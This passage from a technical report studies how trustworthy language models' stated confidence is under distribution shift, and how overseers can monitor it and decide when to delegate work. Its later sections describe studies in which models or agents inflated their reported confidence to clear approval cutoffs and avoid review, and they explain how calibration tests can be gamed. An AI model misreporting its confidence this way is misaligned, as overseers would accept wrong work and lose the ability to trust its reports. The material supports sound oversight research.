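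When forecasting a public event, a model can also base its confidence on past frequencies and other people's expectations, which it can look up, whereas judging its own code or proof requires it to notice its own mistakes, and it may not. In one case, models applied a correct fact about one coin's production schedule to a different coin, and search did not prevent the error because the fact itself was accurate.

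Still, the forecasting results make it less likely that models' stated confidence is poor because they can't express graded probabilities. Current models can give probabilities that roughly match observed frequencies, at least when they have relevant evidence. When a model judges its own answers, the evidence equivalent to a news archive would be a record of how often it had been right on similar tasks, which it normally doesn't see when answering a single question.

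## What happens when the questions change

A record of a model's past answers is useful only if it also holds for the questions the model gets next. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the questions used to verify a model's confidence and the questions people later ask it. For example, a tester may have used exam questions while customers ask about their own problems, or may have tested in English while users write in Arabic. Not every shift ruins calibration, and the three terms of the Brier score show whether one has.

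### Two shifts in the same example

After recalibration, the model with 1,000 answers had 600 at a stated probability of 0.70 and 400 at 0.45, and both probabilities matched the observed frequencies. Suppose the model answers another 1,000 questions. In one scenario, the questions are harder and the model's confidence reflects this. Only 200 answers are at 0.70 and 800 are at 0.45, and each group is still right as often as stated. In the other scenario, 800 answers are at 0.70 and 200 are at 0.45, but only 45% of the first group and 40% of the second are correct.

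| | Original | Only the mix changes | Accuracy changes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at 0.70 | 600, 70% correct | 200, 70% correct | 800, 45% correct |
| Answers at 0.45 | 400, 45% correct | 800, 45% correct | 200, 40% correct |
| Base rate | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0 | 0.0505 |
| Resolution | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.0004 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.2464 |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.24 | 0.2965 |

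When only the mix changes, the Brier score gets worse, although the stated probabilities are as trustworthy as before. An overseer who accepts every answer given with 0.70 confidence accepts fewer answers, and 30% are wrong, as expected. When accuracy changes too, the same overseer accepts 800 answers and expects 240 errors, but gets 440. Average confidence has risen from 60% to 65%, while accuracy has fallen from 60% to 44%. Recalibrating would remove the reliability term, but the score would then be 0.246, which is no better in practice than stating 44% every time, because resolution is almost zero.

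Without grading anything, the overseer can count how many answers received each stated probability. In the first scenario, that is enough to predict the number of correct answers: 200 × 0.70 + 800 × 0.45 = 500. In the second, the same calculation predicts 650, and the true number is 440. The reason is that the forecast-outcome pairs have two sources of variation,

Pr(p, o) = Pr(p) × Pr(o | p),

and ungraded answers carry information only about the first factor, the frequency of each stated probability. Accuracy could collapse while the counts stayed at 600 and 400, and the ungraded answers would show no change at all.

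A change in the mix of subjects can alter the second factor even if the model is as good at each subject as before. In an earlier variant of the example, half of the 600 answers now at 0.70 were about arithmetic, and 90% of those were correct. The other half were about history, and 50% of those were correct. If history's share rises to three quarters, the group's accuracy becomes 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.60, so the stated 0.70 is 10 percentage points too high. Ungraded data can help in this case, provided accuracy within each subject has stayed the same and the overseer knows the subject of each question.

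### Accuracy near the training data, consistency further away

Whether confidence survives a shift depends partly on what it tracks. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy and then examined what the models had learned. The questions were multiple-choice, on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the models had to answer directly, without written reasoning. For each question, the group read off the probability that the model assigned to each option. It defined the model's accuracy on a question as the probability of the correct option. It defined *output consistency* as

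1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H = −Σ q log q is the entropy of their probabilities q. Consistency is 1 if one option has all the probability and 0 if all options are equally likely.

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88, whichever option is correct. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it is not.

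The group fine-tuned each model together with a probe that predicted the model's accuracy before it answered. They then tested on whole topics, such as ophthalmology and philosophy, that were absent from the training data. On these topics, the models' verbalized confidence before training had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's estimate had a correlation of 0.73. Part of the gain may come from replacing a written number with a probe, but the group was more interested in how the trained confidence behaved.

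On the medical questions, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was high on questions it nearly always got right and on many it nearly always got wrong, so the plot of confidence against accuracy was U-shaped. Its confidence never fell below the chance level of 25%, although its accuracy was far lower than that on questions where it usually chose the same wrong option. In arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

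The difference seems to depend on how close the test questions are to the training data. The arithmetic test topic, multiplication by a single digit, closely resembles the sums in the training set, whereas ophthalmology differs more from the other medical topics. When the group gave the arithmetic-trained models academic and medical questions, the models' confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy, as the other models' confidence did. The group also used a language model that converts text to vectors to measure how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the 100 most similar training questions. The greater the distance, the more closely confidence tended to follow consistency rather than accuracy (correlation 0.49).

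During training, the models learned to track consistency first. On academic and medical subjects, they later learned to predict their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but this did not carry over to the test topics. The group interprets the two signals as different kinds of self-knowledge. On this view, a model can estimate its consistency on any question from its current state, but it has to learn its accuracy from experience of similar questions, as an outside observer would learn the model's strengths from its record. To check whether the probe was just reading the option probabilities from the end of the network, the group repeated the training with a probe in the middle. Confidence still tracked consistency, but most of the advantage for accuracy in arithmetic disappeared, and so did the relationship with distance (0.07).

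These are correlations, so they do not measure calibration. The models were also small and did not reason before answering, but the result explains why a misconception is so hard to detect when a model repeats it consistently. Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 familiar questions the same way every time and is right on 90% of them. Recalibration then assigns a confidence of 0.90 to completely consistent answers. In a new field where the model has learned more false claims, its answers are just as consistent but only 60% are right. Its confidence stays at 0.90, which gives a reliability term of 0.09. Sampling more answers would not reveal the errors, because the model would repeat them.

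### Confidence trained on mathematics, tested elsewhere

Several groups have trained models to state their confidence on mathematics, where grading is easy, and then tested them on other subjects. *CALIBER* used 30,000 problems with numerical answers for training. Its test sets included TriviaQA, SimpleQA and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The skill scores below follow from its Brier scores and accuracies.

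| Questions | Model size | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7 billion | 78% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.24 |
| TriviaQA | 7 billion | 63% | 0.082 | 0.809 | 0.26 |
| GPQA | 7 billion | 38% | 0.093 | 0.585 | −0.04 |
| SimpleQA | 7 billion | 5% | 0.296 | 0.669 | −2.4 |
| Mathematics | 30 billion | 82% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 0.23 |
| TriviaQA | 30 billion | 57% | 0.111 | 0.857 | 0.31 |
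| GPQA | 30 billion | 58% | 0.025 | 0.731 | 0.16 |
| SimpleQA | 30 billion | 5% | 0.399 | 0.673 | −3.6 |

The method worked well in some cases. The larger model was about as well calibrated on science as on mathematics. On TriviaQA, both models had a much higher ECE than in training but lost no skill, since their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as before. On SimpleQA, the training still helped, because a version of the smaller model trained only to answer correctly did worse, with an ECE of 0.789. But someone who knew that the model gets 5% of such questions right would do far better by ignoring its confidence.

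*CALIBER* shows that a test on familiar questions can be a poor guide to calibration on unfamiliar ones. Its method trains the confidence a model states before reasoning to match the share of its sampled answers that are correct, and the confidence it states after reasoning to match whether its particular answer is correct. Swapping these two targets made the smaller model slightly better calibrated on mathematics (0.024 instead of 0.028, where lower is better) but much worse on TriviaQA (0.128 instead of 0.082) and SimpleQA (0.529 instead of 0.296).

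Other training methods for the same purpose lose more calibration when the questions change. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the reinforcement learning method with a Brier penalty. From an easier to a harder set of mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 39.1% but average confidence fell by only 9.7%. The average ECE was 0.145 on eight mathematics sets and 0.312 on eight sets of general questions. They attribute this to the model almost always stating high confidence before reinforcement learning, so it rarely gives low numbers and rarely gets feedback on them. When they first fine-tuned the model on examples spread evenly over the whole range of confidence, the two averages fell to 0.086 and 0.182, which narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar questions but left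 it large.

A shift can also make confidence too low. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence before answering. They rewarded the confidence for matching the model's current success rate on the question, and the answer for being correct. After training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, they compared its ECE with that of two alternatives attached to a model trained only for accuracy: a probe, and a separate small language model that predicts success from the question.

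| | Mathematics | Code | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated first | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Probe | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Separate model | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

About 77% of the programs from the model with the probe were correct, so an ECE of 0.71 means the probe gave very low confidence to mostly correct work. An overseer relying on it would waste time reviewing good programs rather than accept bad ones. On factual questions, the same probe had the lowest error of the three. A probe that Xi and colleagues trained on TriviaQA also worked on other factual questions, so probes do not always fail outside their training data.

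When Li and colleagues trained the same model on code instead, the ECE of confidence stated first was 0.09 on code, 0.14 on mathematics and 0.15 on factual questions. Transfer therefore depended on the training subject as well as the method. Some of their mathematics sets are small, so the averages for that subject are imprecise.

### Recalibrating without grades

When grading is the obstacle, agreement between answers might replace it. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) ask a model each question twice and record whether the two answers agree. Each pair gives only a yes or no, but among many answers with similar token-level confidence, the share of agreeing pairs estimates the model's average consistency. They then use isotonic regression to convert each token-level confidence into that estimate. In a second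 version, they first train a probe to predict agreement. Once fitted, both versions need only one answer per question.

The method needs no answer key, so an overseer can refit it whenever the questions change. But it makes confidence match consistency, and the overseer wants it to match accuracy. At any stated confidence,

|accuracy − confidence| ≤ |consistency − confidence| + |accuracy − consistency|.

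More ungraded questions reduce the first term on the right and do nothing about the second, which is where repeated errors appear.

Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on two mathematics sets and six of the models on three sets of factual questions. They fitted the method either on questions from the test set's own source or on those from another set of the same type. These are the average ECEs:

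| | Mathematics, same set | Mathematics, other set | Factual, same set | Factual, other set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token-level confidence | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Recalibrated on agreement | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Trained to predict agreement | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Agreement with 100 further answers | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

When the new questions came from the same set, recalibrated token-level confidence was as good as the trained version in mathematics and better on factual questions. When mathematics questions came from another set, it was worse than no recalibration, probably because the same token probability corresponded to different rates of agreement in the two sets. The trained version was more robust, including when the language changed. When fitted on some languages and tested on others, it had an ECE of 0.076, compared with 0.135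 for the raw confidence. Comparing each new answer with 100 others involves no fitting, so a mismatch between sets can't make it less accurate. Its higher error on factual questions reflects how often models repeat a wrong fact.

### How weather services cope

Weather services correct their models' output with statistics from past forecasts, a step they call postprocessing. *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019) points out that most of these methods assume a stable relationship between forecasts and observations. Seasons and updates to the weather model both disturb that relationship. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) describes wind gust forecasts from 2010 to 2023, when three updates drastically changed the model's systematic errors. Corrections learned on an old version may not improve the new version's forecasts. Users of commercial language models face the same problem, often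 several times a year.

One response is to divide the data into subsets and correct each one separately. According to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), separate corrections for each station generally work better than one for the whole region if the records are long enough. Where the records are too short, meteorologists group stations with similar climates or similar forecast errors. For a language model, correcting arithmetic and history separately would have protected the overseer in the earlier example. The drawback is that each correction is fitted on less data. *Isotonic Distributional Regression* considered fitting corrections for rain forecasts only on data from the same season, but the loss of data outweighed the benefit.

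Another is a *rolling window*, which drops the oldest forecasts as new ones arrive. *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* (2013) gives 20 to 40 days as a common length. *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026) refitted its correction for each day of 2018 on the latest 40 days. *Isotonic Distributional Regression* found that a window of 720 days was close to optimal for two established methods of correcting rain forecasts.

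The same trade-off applies to an overseer who keeps checking a model. The observed frequency has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points with a window of 50 graded answers at 0.70, and 2 points with a window of 500. If accuracy drifts down by one point per 100 answers, the longer window lags by about 2.5 points but still gives a more accurate estimate overall. If a new model version cuts accuracy by 25 points at once, the longer window is still off by more than 22 points after 50 new answers, so the overseer should discard the old data.

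Some evidence from meteorology favours long records, even when the forecasting model has changed. *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts* (2024) cites research in which several years of data, including model changes, gave better corrections than a window of recent days. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (2020) adds that rare events may require a long record even if the model changed during it, although performance often drops for a while after an update. An overseer may likewise need a long record to assess errors made at 99% confidence, because they are rare.

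The ideal solution, according to the same review, is to run the new model on old cases. Meteorologists call the results *reforecasts*. Hamill, Whitaker and Mullen (2006), in *Reforecasts*, used a 1998 version of the US global weather model to compute 15 two-week forecasts for every day since 1979. Because all the forecasts come from one version, comparing them with decades of past weather reveals that version's systematic errors. Hamill, Hagedorn and Whitaker (2008), in *Calibration of Probabilistic ECMWF and GFS Temperature and Precipitation Forecasts Using Reforecasts*, found that the old model's calibrated forecasts had more skill than the raw forecasts of a newer European model. Calibrating short-range temperature forecasts required little data, while rain forecasts benefited from a large sample.

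The main obstacle is the amount of computing required, but *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing* (2019) reports that the European forecasting centre and the US National Weather Service each produce hundreds of reforecasts a week. Scoring many years together also brings back the problem of mixed base rates. According to the slides *Exploring ensemble forecast calibration issues using reforecast data sets*, the conventional skill score over 25 years may be too high for this reason.

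### Why old questions are weaker evidence for language models

An overseer can do the same with a language model by keeping the graded questions, putting them to each new version with the same elicitation protocol, and recalibrating before anyone uses that version. Running a few thousand questions takes little computation compared with simulating decades of weather. But the new version's training data may include the old questions and their answers, whereas a physics-based weather model calculates its forecast from the state of the atmosphere on the starting day and has no record of what happened next.

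Suppose a new version of a model states 0.9 confidence for a group of answers and is right on 70% of the questions it has not seen. If 40% of the old questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right, its observed frequency is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.82. The overseer then corrects 0.9 to 0.82, which is 12 percentage points too high for new questions. If the model instead states 0.99 for the questions it remembers, the correction for 0.9 is accurate, but the test overstates the resolution the model will have in use.

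Questions written after the training cutoff avoid the problem, as do private questions that never reach a model's developer. Both are scarce, and a question stays private only as long as nobody sends it to a service that might train on it. Changing the numbers in old mathematics problems produces more questions, though a model may still remember the method. Reforecasts of language models are therefore better for finding a version's faults than for showing that it is reliable. If a new version is overconfident even on questions it may have memorized, it will probably be at least as overconfident on new ones.

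### What shift detectors and weighted guarantees assume

A *shift detector* compares old and new questions without using outcomes. One common design trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier does better than chance on questions it wasn't trained on, the sets differ. This test doesn't show whether the difference harms calibration, so both scenarios at the start of this section could trigger the detector, although only the second damages calibration. A detector can also miss a harmful change. When a government changes a tax rate, people may keep asking the same questions in the same words, even though the model's old answer is now wrong.

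The distance measure that Yax and colleagues used might serve as a warning that confidence has stopped tracking accuracy. However, its correlation of 0.49 means that it explains only about a quarter of the variation, and it explained almost none when the probe was in the middle of the network.

If the overseer knows how the questions have changed, *importance weighting* can adjust the old results. Each old answer gets a weight equal to the share of its type among the new questions divided by its share among the old ones. When history rises from half to three quarters of the group, each history answer counts 1.5 times and each arithmetic answer 0.5 times. The weighted frequency is

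(0.5 × 270 + 1.5 × 150) / 600 = 0.60,

which is the correct value for the new mix. Uneven weights waste data, and these 600 answers are now about as informative as 480 equally weighted ones.

*Conformal methods* use past cases to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. Suppose an overseer has 99 wrong answers from the past and accepts only new answers whose confidence is above the fifth highest of these. A new wrong answer then has at most a 5% chance of acceptance, whatever the quality of the confidence signal. The proof requires only that the old and new wrong answers are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Under a shift, they are not. Weighted conformal methods restore the guarantee by weighting past cases in the same way as above, but they depend on three assumptions:

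- For questions with the same recorded features, the model's answers, its confidence and its chance of being right follow the same pattern as before.
- Every type of new question also occurs among the old ones.
- The weights are accurate.

The tax example violates the first assumption, and a new subject violates the second. The third is hard to satisfy with free text, because a classifier that separates old questions from new ones almost perfectly produces very large weights for a few old answers and weights near zero for the rest. Ungraded data can expose problems with the second and third assumptions, but only outcomes can test the first. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their method, whose mathematical guarantee no longer applies once the questions change.

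Even when the guarantee holds, it limits only the share of wrong answers that pass the threshold, not the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which an overseer also cares about. If 900 of 1,000 new answers are wrong, 45 of them may pass. If half of the 100 correct answers pass too, 45 of the 95 accepted answers are wrong.

### Monitoring after deployment

Only outcomes can show whether accuracy has changed at a given confidence, so an overseer has to keep grading some answers after putting a model into use. Low-confidence answers are reviewed anyway, but the overseer must also grade a random sample of the accepted ones. In the second scenario, reviewing all 200 answers at 0.45 would show an accuracy of 40%, a difference that could easily be chance. The 800 accepted answers, where confidence and accuracy differ by 25 points, would remain unchecked. If the overseer grades all 200 doubtful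 answers and 40 of the 800 accepted ones, each of the 40 should count 20 times in the overall score.

Large drops in accuracy can be detected with few graded answers. Suppose the overseer grades 25 accepted answers with a stated confidence of 0.70 each week and raises an alarm if 13 or fewer are correct. If accuracy has fallen to 45%, the alarm has an 82% chance of going off in the first week. If accuracy is still 70%, it goes off by mistake in about 4% of weeks. Reliably detecting a smaller drop, from 70% to 65%, takes about 530 graded answers.

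Frequent checking also makes false alarms more likely. If each weekly check has a 4% chance of a false alarm, the overseer has about a 90% chance of at least one in a year. A stricter threshold reduces that chance but delays the detection of real changes. Sequential tests keep the overall rate of false alarms below a chosen limit however often someone looks at the results.

The overseer can use shift detectors and falling agreement to decide when to grade more answers. An alarm from graded answers shows that the old correction has failed, but not why. The questions may have become harder, the provider may have changed the model, or the model may have started to report its confidence differently because something now depends on the number. Asking the current model the old questions with the original protocol helps to separate these causes. If the results on the old questions have not changed,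 the new questions are the more likely cause.

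## What happens when confidence is rewarded

Stated confidence can also change when it affects more than the model's score. If an overseer accepts answers above a certain confidence without review, or lets an agent (a model that takes actions, such as changing files) proceed without asking, stating higher confidence also leads to less oversight. The Brier score favours honest reports only if nothing else depends on them.

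### Why the best report is no longer the honest one

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse an agent with two incentives: a Brier penalty with weight C, and a reward with weight A for acting without approval. Suppose an answer has a true probability p of being correct and the agent reports r. As before, only the (r − p)² part of the expected Brier penalty depends on the report. In the simplest case the reward rises in proportion to the report, as it would if the overseer approved 70% of the answers reported at 70%. Apart from a constant, the expected payoff is then

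A r − C(r − p)².

Its slope, A − 2C(r − p), is zero at

r = p + A/(2C).

If A/C is 0.2, the best report is ten percentage points too high. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct is reported at 80%, and any answer with a chance above 90% is reported at 100%. A heavier penalty shrinks the exaggeration but never removes it. Lovén and colleagues prove that a smooth reward leaves a strictly proper score proper only if the reward is the same for every report.

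Overseers more often use a cutoff. Suppose they approve everything reported at 0.9 or above. Raising a report from p to 0.9 earns A and costs C(0.9 − p)², so it pays whenever

A/C > (0.9 − p)².

With A/C = 0.04, this holds for every p above 0.7. The model reports exactly 0.9 for all answers with p between 0.7 and 0.9, because a report between p and 0.9 would add to the penalty without bringing any reward, and one above 0.9 would increase the penalty further without increasing the reward. Halving the width of that range requires four times the penalty. No finite penalty eliminates the range, because raising a report from 0.899 to 0.9 adds only a millionth of C to the penalty.

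The same conflict affects human experts. An engineer who will lead a project if it goes ahead has a reason to overstate its chances of success, whatever score the forecast later receives. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) points out that standard scoring rules assume the expert has no stake in the decision.

### What an overseer would see

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 at each of five true probabilities, and always makes the report with the highest payoff:

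| True probability | Honest report | Proportional reward (A/C = 0.2) | Cutoff at 0.9 (A/C = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| **Reliability** | 0 | 0.0085 | 0.0060 |
| **Resolution** | 0.0134 | 0.0134 | 0.0124 |
| **Brier score** | 0.1525 | 0.1610 | 0.1595 |

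With the proportional reward, every point in the reliability diagram lies 0.10 below the diagonal, except the last, which lies 0.05 below. The groups remain separate, so recalibration can fully correct the stated probabilities. With the cutoff, three points merge into one at a stated probability of 0.90 and an observed frequency of 0.80, and the other two stay on the diagonal. Recalibration can correct 0.90 to 0.80, but it can't separate the answers at 75% from those at 85%.

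Strategic reporting hardly changes the Brier score, but it leads the overseer to accept many more wrong answers. With honest reports, 200 answers pass the cutoff and 10 of them are wrong. With strategic reports, 800 pass and 130 are wrong, although their stated confidence implies only 70 errors.

A cluster of reports at 0.90 proves little on its own, because models favour round numbers anyway. It is more suspicious if it appeared only after the overseer introduced the cutoff. To confirm an exaggeration of size Δ, the overseer has to grade answers at that stated confidence. Lovén and colleagues show that

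K = 2 ln(1/ε)/Δ²

graded answers are enough to keep the chance of a false alarm and the chance of a miss below ε. For ε = 5%, this gives about 600 answers for a gap of 0.10 and 15,000 for a gap of 0.02. The formula is cautious because it covers every possible probability. Telling 0.80 from 0.90 takes about 130. Exaggeration is easiest to catch at 100%, where one error refutes the claim: if the true accuracy is 90%, 29 answers have a 95% chance of including an error.

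### Selecting answers for their confidence

Lovén and colleagues tested the theory with Best-of-N selection, in which a program generates N answers to a task and keeps the one with the highest payoff. They used Qwen2.5-7B, 100 tasks in arithmetic, factual knowledge and programming, and up to 32 answers per task. Each answer's confidence was its length-normalized token probability. Its payoff combined a Brier penalty, calculated from the confidence and the known correctness, with a reward if the confidence cleared a cutoff. The experiment covered 540 combinations of N, reward, cutoff and random seed.

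Without the reward, choosing the best of 32 answers instead of a single one halved the Brier score. With the largest reward (A/C = 4), the selected answers scored 41% worse than those selected without the reward. On tasks where the model's accuracy was below a cutoff of 0.7, 66% of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% of single answers. Choosing at random among the 32 also gave 19%, so choosing the best answer caused the clustering. Two other open models, Gemma 2 and Yi, gave the same results on all five of the study's hypotheses.

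The experiment is still weak evidence of how a model would behave. The model never learned to exaggerate. Its confidence rose because a program that knew the correct answers selected different outputs. Part of the result also follows from arithmetic, since the Brier penalty can't exceed 1. If A/C is greater than 1, any answer above the cutoff scores better than any answer below it. Exaggeration was concentrated on hard tasks, but random selection produced the same contrast, so the pattern is little evidence about incentives. Verbalized confidence was unusable because 93% of the selected answers stated 100% and the rest stated 95%.

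### Telling models what is at stake

In two experiments, language models chose what confidence to report. In one, described in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six agents searched the web for each of 200 queries, and a coordinator used the two that reported the highest confidence. The researchers fixed each agent's search result, then asked for its confidence under different payoff rules. Rewarding agents for being chosen raised their confidence by 22 percentage points compared with a neutral request, and 96% of the eligible agents moved above the cutoff. Adding a Brier penalty reduced the rise to 7 points, but 52% still moved above it. When agents could use a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each report, 75% did so despite the penalty, which is expected if better calculation brings reports closer to the theoretical optimum.

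*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) tested the open model gpt-oss-120b in a setting where it earned a fee whenever a simulated user delegated a task to it. No score penalized exaggeration, though the user could lose trust in the model after a failure and act on that in a second round. The prompt gave the true chance of success, 85% for easy tasks and 15% for hard ones, and described the model as a "strategic" agent whose report did not have to match it. The model reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones. Since it had been given the probabilities, poor self-knowledge can't explain the false reports. However, the rate of false reports depended on the prompt, and a different wording raised it to 86%.

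Arghal and colleagues then asked the same model 478 real mathematics questions, both plainly and as part of the game:

| | Asked plainly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Accuracy | 73% | 67% |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy at 90% confidence or more | 87% | 74% |

The game doubled the overconfidence and halved the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, so recalibration alone would not undo the harm. Much of the added overconfidence came from lower accuracy, and the experiment doesn't show why accuracy fell. Even so, a verification test that mentions no reward can poorly predict the same model's confidence when a reward is at stake.

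### Do deployed models meet the assumptions?

Lovén and colleagues' main theorem is that no agent can always choose the most useful action, report that action's true probability of success, and act without approval if the probability is below the cutoff on some tasks. An honest report on those tasks doesn't clear the cutoff. Deployed models certainly face such tasks, but the theorem alone doesn't predict that a model will exaggerate. That prediction also assumes that the agent knows its true probability, that a proper score applies to every report, that the reward for approval outweighs the penalty, and that the agent or its training finds the best report.

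Models have only partial information about their chances of being correct. Probes find information about correctness that verbalized confidence omits, but they miss consistent misconceptions. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces a substantial share of verbalized overconfidence to a small set of internal components that are insensitive to correctness. This default towards high numbers would inflate confidence even if the model didn't calculate rewards. Lovén and colleagues reply that the model need not estimate p or plan anything, because training can favour exaggerated reports by rewarding them more. With a sharp cutoff, though, a slightly higher report only reduces the reward, so training can reinforce exaggeration only after the model has produced much higher reports.

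The assumption about scoring fails for ordinary training on human preferences, which, as Lovén and colleagues note, includes no proper score. Nothing in that training opposes exaggeration. Reward models stand in for human judges during training, and *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every one it tested preferred responses with high stated confidence. Training with a Brier reward, as in RLCR, scores confidence but doesn't reward permission. Its reward for a correct answer doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the score stays proper. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives general conditions under which rewards that combine correctness with a confidence score encourage both accuracy and calibration.

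Adding a cutoff to a finished model doesn't change its weights, and can affect its reports only if the prompt mentions the cutoff. The incentive arises if the developer later trains on, or selects for, work completed without interruption. The derivation therefore best describes a system whose developer rewards both calibrated confidence and unsupervised work. No one has yet tested whether gradient training on both rewards makes reports cluster at the cutoff, as the derivation predicts.

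### Removing the incentive

Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies. One is *commitment*, in which the overseer fixes which tasks the agent may do alone before seeing any reports, and sends the rest to a competent person or system. If permission depends only on the type of task, the agent gains nothing by exaggerating. However, their version also requires the agent to hand over permitted tasks on which its chance of success is too low, and they assume that someone can enforce this. Enforcement is difficult for the same reason that detection takes so many graded answers.

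The other is to get the confidence estimate from a model that isn't rewarded when the agent's answer is approved. This second model, the critic, estimates the probability that the answer is correct, and its training rewards only its Brier score. The overseer applies the cutoff to the critic's estimate. A probe could fill this role as long as nobody trains the agent to raise the probe's estimate. The critic needs access to the information the agent has, and even a good Brier score doesn't guarantee safe decisions. Halving the critic's typical error cuts that error's contribution to the Brier score to a quarter, but only halves the share of tasks the critic wrongly approves.

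A third approach still relies on the agent's own report but cancels the benefit of being chosen. Zhou and colleagues deducted the value of that benefit from each agent's payoff and kept the Brier penalty. With the payoff tool, the share of agents crossing the cutoff fell from 75% to 2%. This approach works only if the designer knows the benefit almost exactly. In a simulation with a 5% error in the assumed value, about 15% of the selections matched those from honest reports. A more elaborate version, which also penalized agents for displacing better ones, raised the match rate to 47%.

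### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

A model can exaggerate its confidence in some answers and still pass a strict calibration test by understating its confidence in others. Suppose it has 100 answers with an 80% chance of being correct and 100 that are certain to be correct, and it states 0.9 for all of them. About 180 of the 200 are correct, so the model appears perfectly calibrated. All 200 clear a cutoff of 0.9, including about 20 errors, whereas only the 100 certain answers would clear it if the model reported honestly. The reliability term is zero in both cases, but the resolution is 0.01 with honest reporting and zero when the model states 0.9 for everything. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) notes that a forecaster can likewise lower its ECE by choosing forecasts to fit its past outcomes.

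A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the events. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against nature, which picks the sequence of outcomes. For any fixed forecasting rule, some sequence will make the forecasts badly calibrated. But a forecaster that chooses its forecasts partly at random can bring stated and observed frequencies as close together as it likes, whatever the sequence, using only the record of earlier forecasts and outcomes. A model answering a fixed set of test questions usually gets no such feedback, but it can do nearly as well by always stating its average accuracy. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that this strategy has a lower expected error than honest forecasting on ECE and the other calibration measures then known, because honest forecasts are spread over many values, which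 adds chance error.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration. A forecaster can achieve calibration using only a record of past outcomes, but resolution requires sorting cases into groups in which the event occurs at different rates.

Resolution can't replace the reliability term, because the proportional reward left resolution unchanged while adding up to ten points to every report. Resolution also needs the earlier safeguards against mixed subjects and deliberately wrong answers, so the overseer should compute both terms within each subject and report accuracy alongside them. The overseer should also collect the answers while the reward is in force.

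## What verified confidence would let an overseer delegate

Once an overseer has verified a model's confidence under the conditions in which people use it, the next step is to decide which answers to accept without review. This depends on two costs as well as the confidence. Let r be the cost of reviewing an answer and e the cost of accepting a wrong one, and assume for now that a review catches and corrects every error. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, reviewing it costs r and accepting it costs (1 − p)e on average. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − p)e is less than r, which means

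p > 1 − r/e.

The right-hand side is the *delegation threshold*. If a review costs 1, the threshold is 0.8 when an error costs 5 and 0.99 when an error costs 100. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that no other threshold has a lower expected cost when confidence is calibrated.

Accepting an answer instead of reviewing it saves r − (1 − p)e, which equals e times the difference between p and the threshold. Accepting therefore saves little when p is just above the threshold and loses a lot when p is far below it.

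### Two models with the same accuracy

The model in the earlier example got 600 of 1,000 answers right, including 70% of the 600 it stated at 0.9 and 45% of the 400 it stated at 0.6. Model G also gets 600 of 1,000 right, but it states 0.96 for half of its answers and 0.24 for the other half, and both numbers match the observed frequencies. With a review cost of 1 and an error cost of 5, the overseer's options are:

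| Strategy | Answers accepted | Errors accepted | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accept everything | 1,000 | 400 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Original model, trusting the raw 0.9 | 600 | 180 | 400 | 1,300 |
| Original model, recalibrated | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Model G | 500 | 20 | 500 | 600 |
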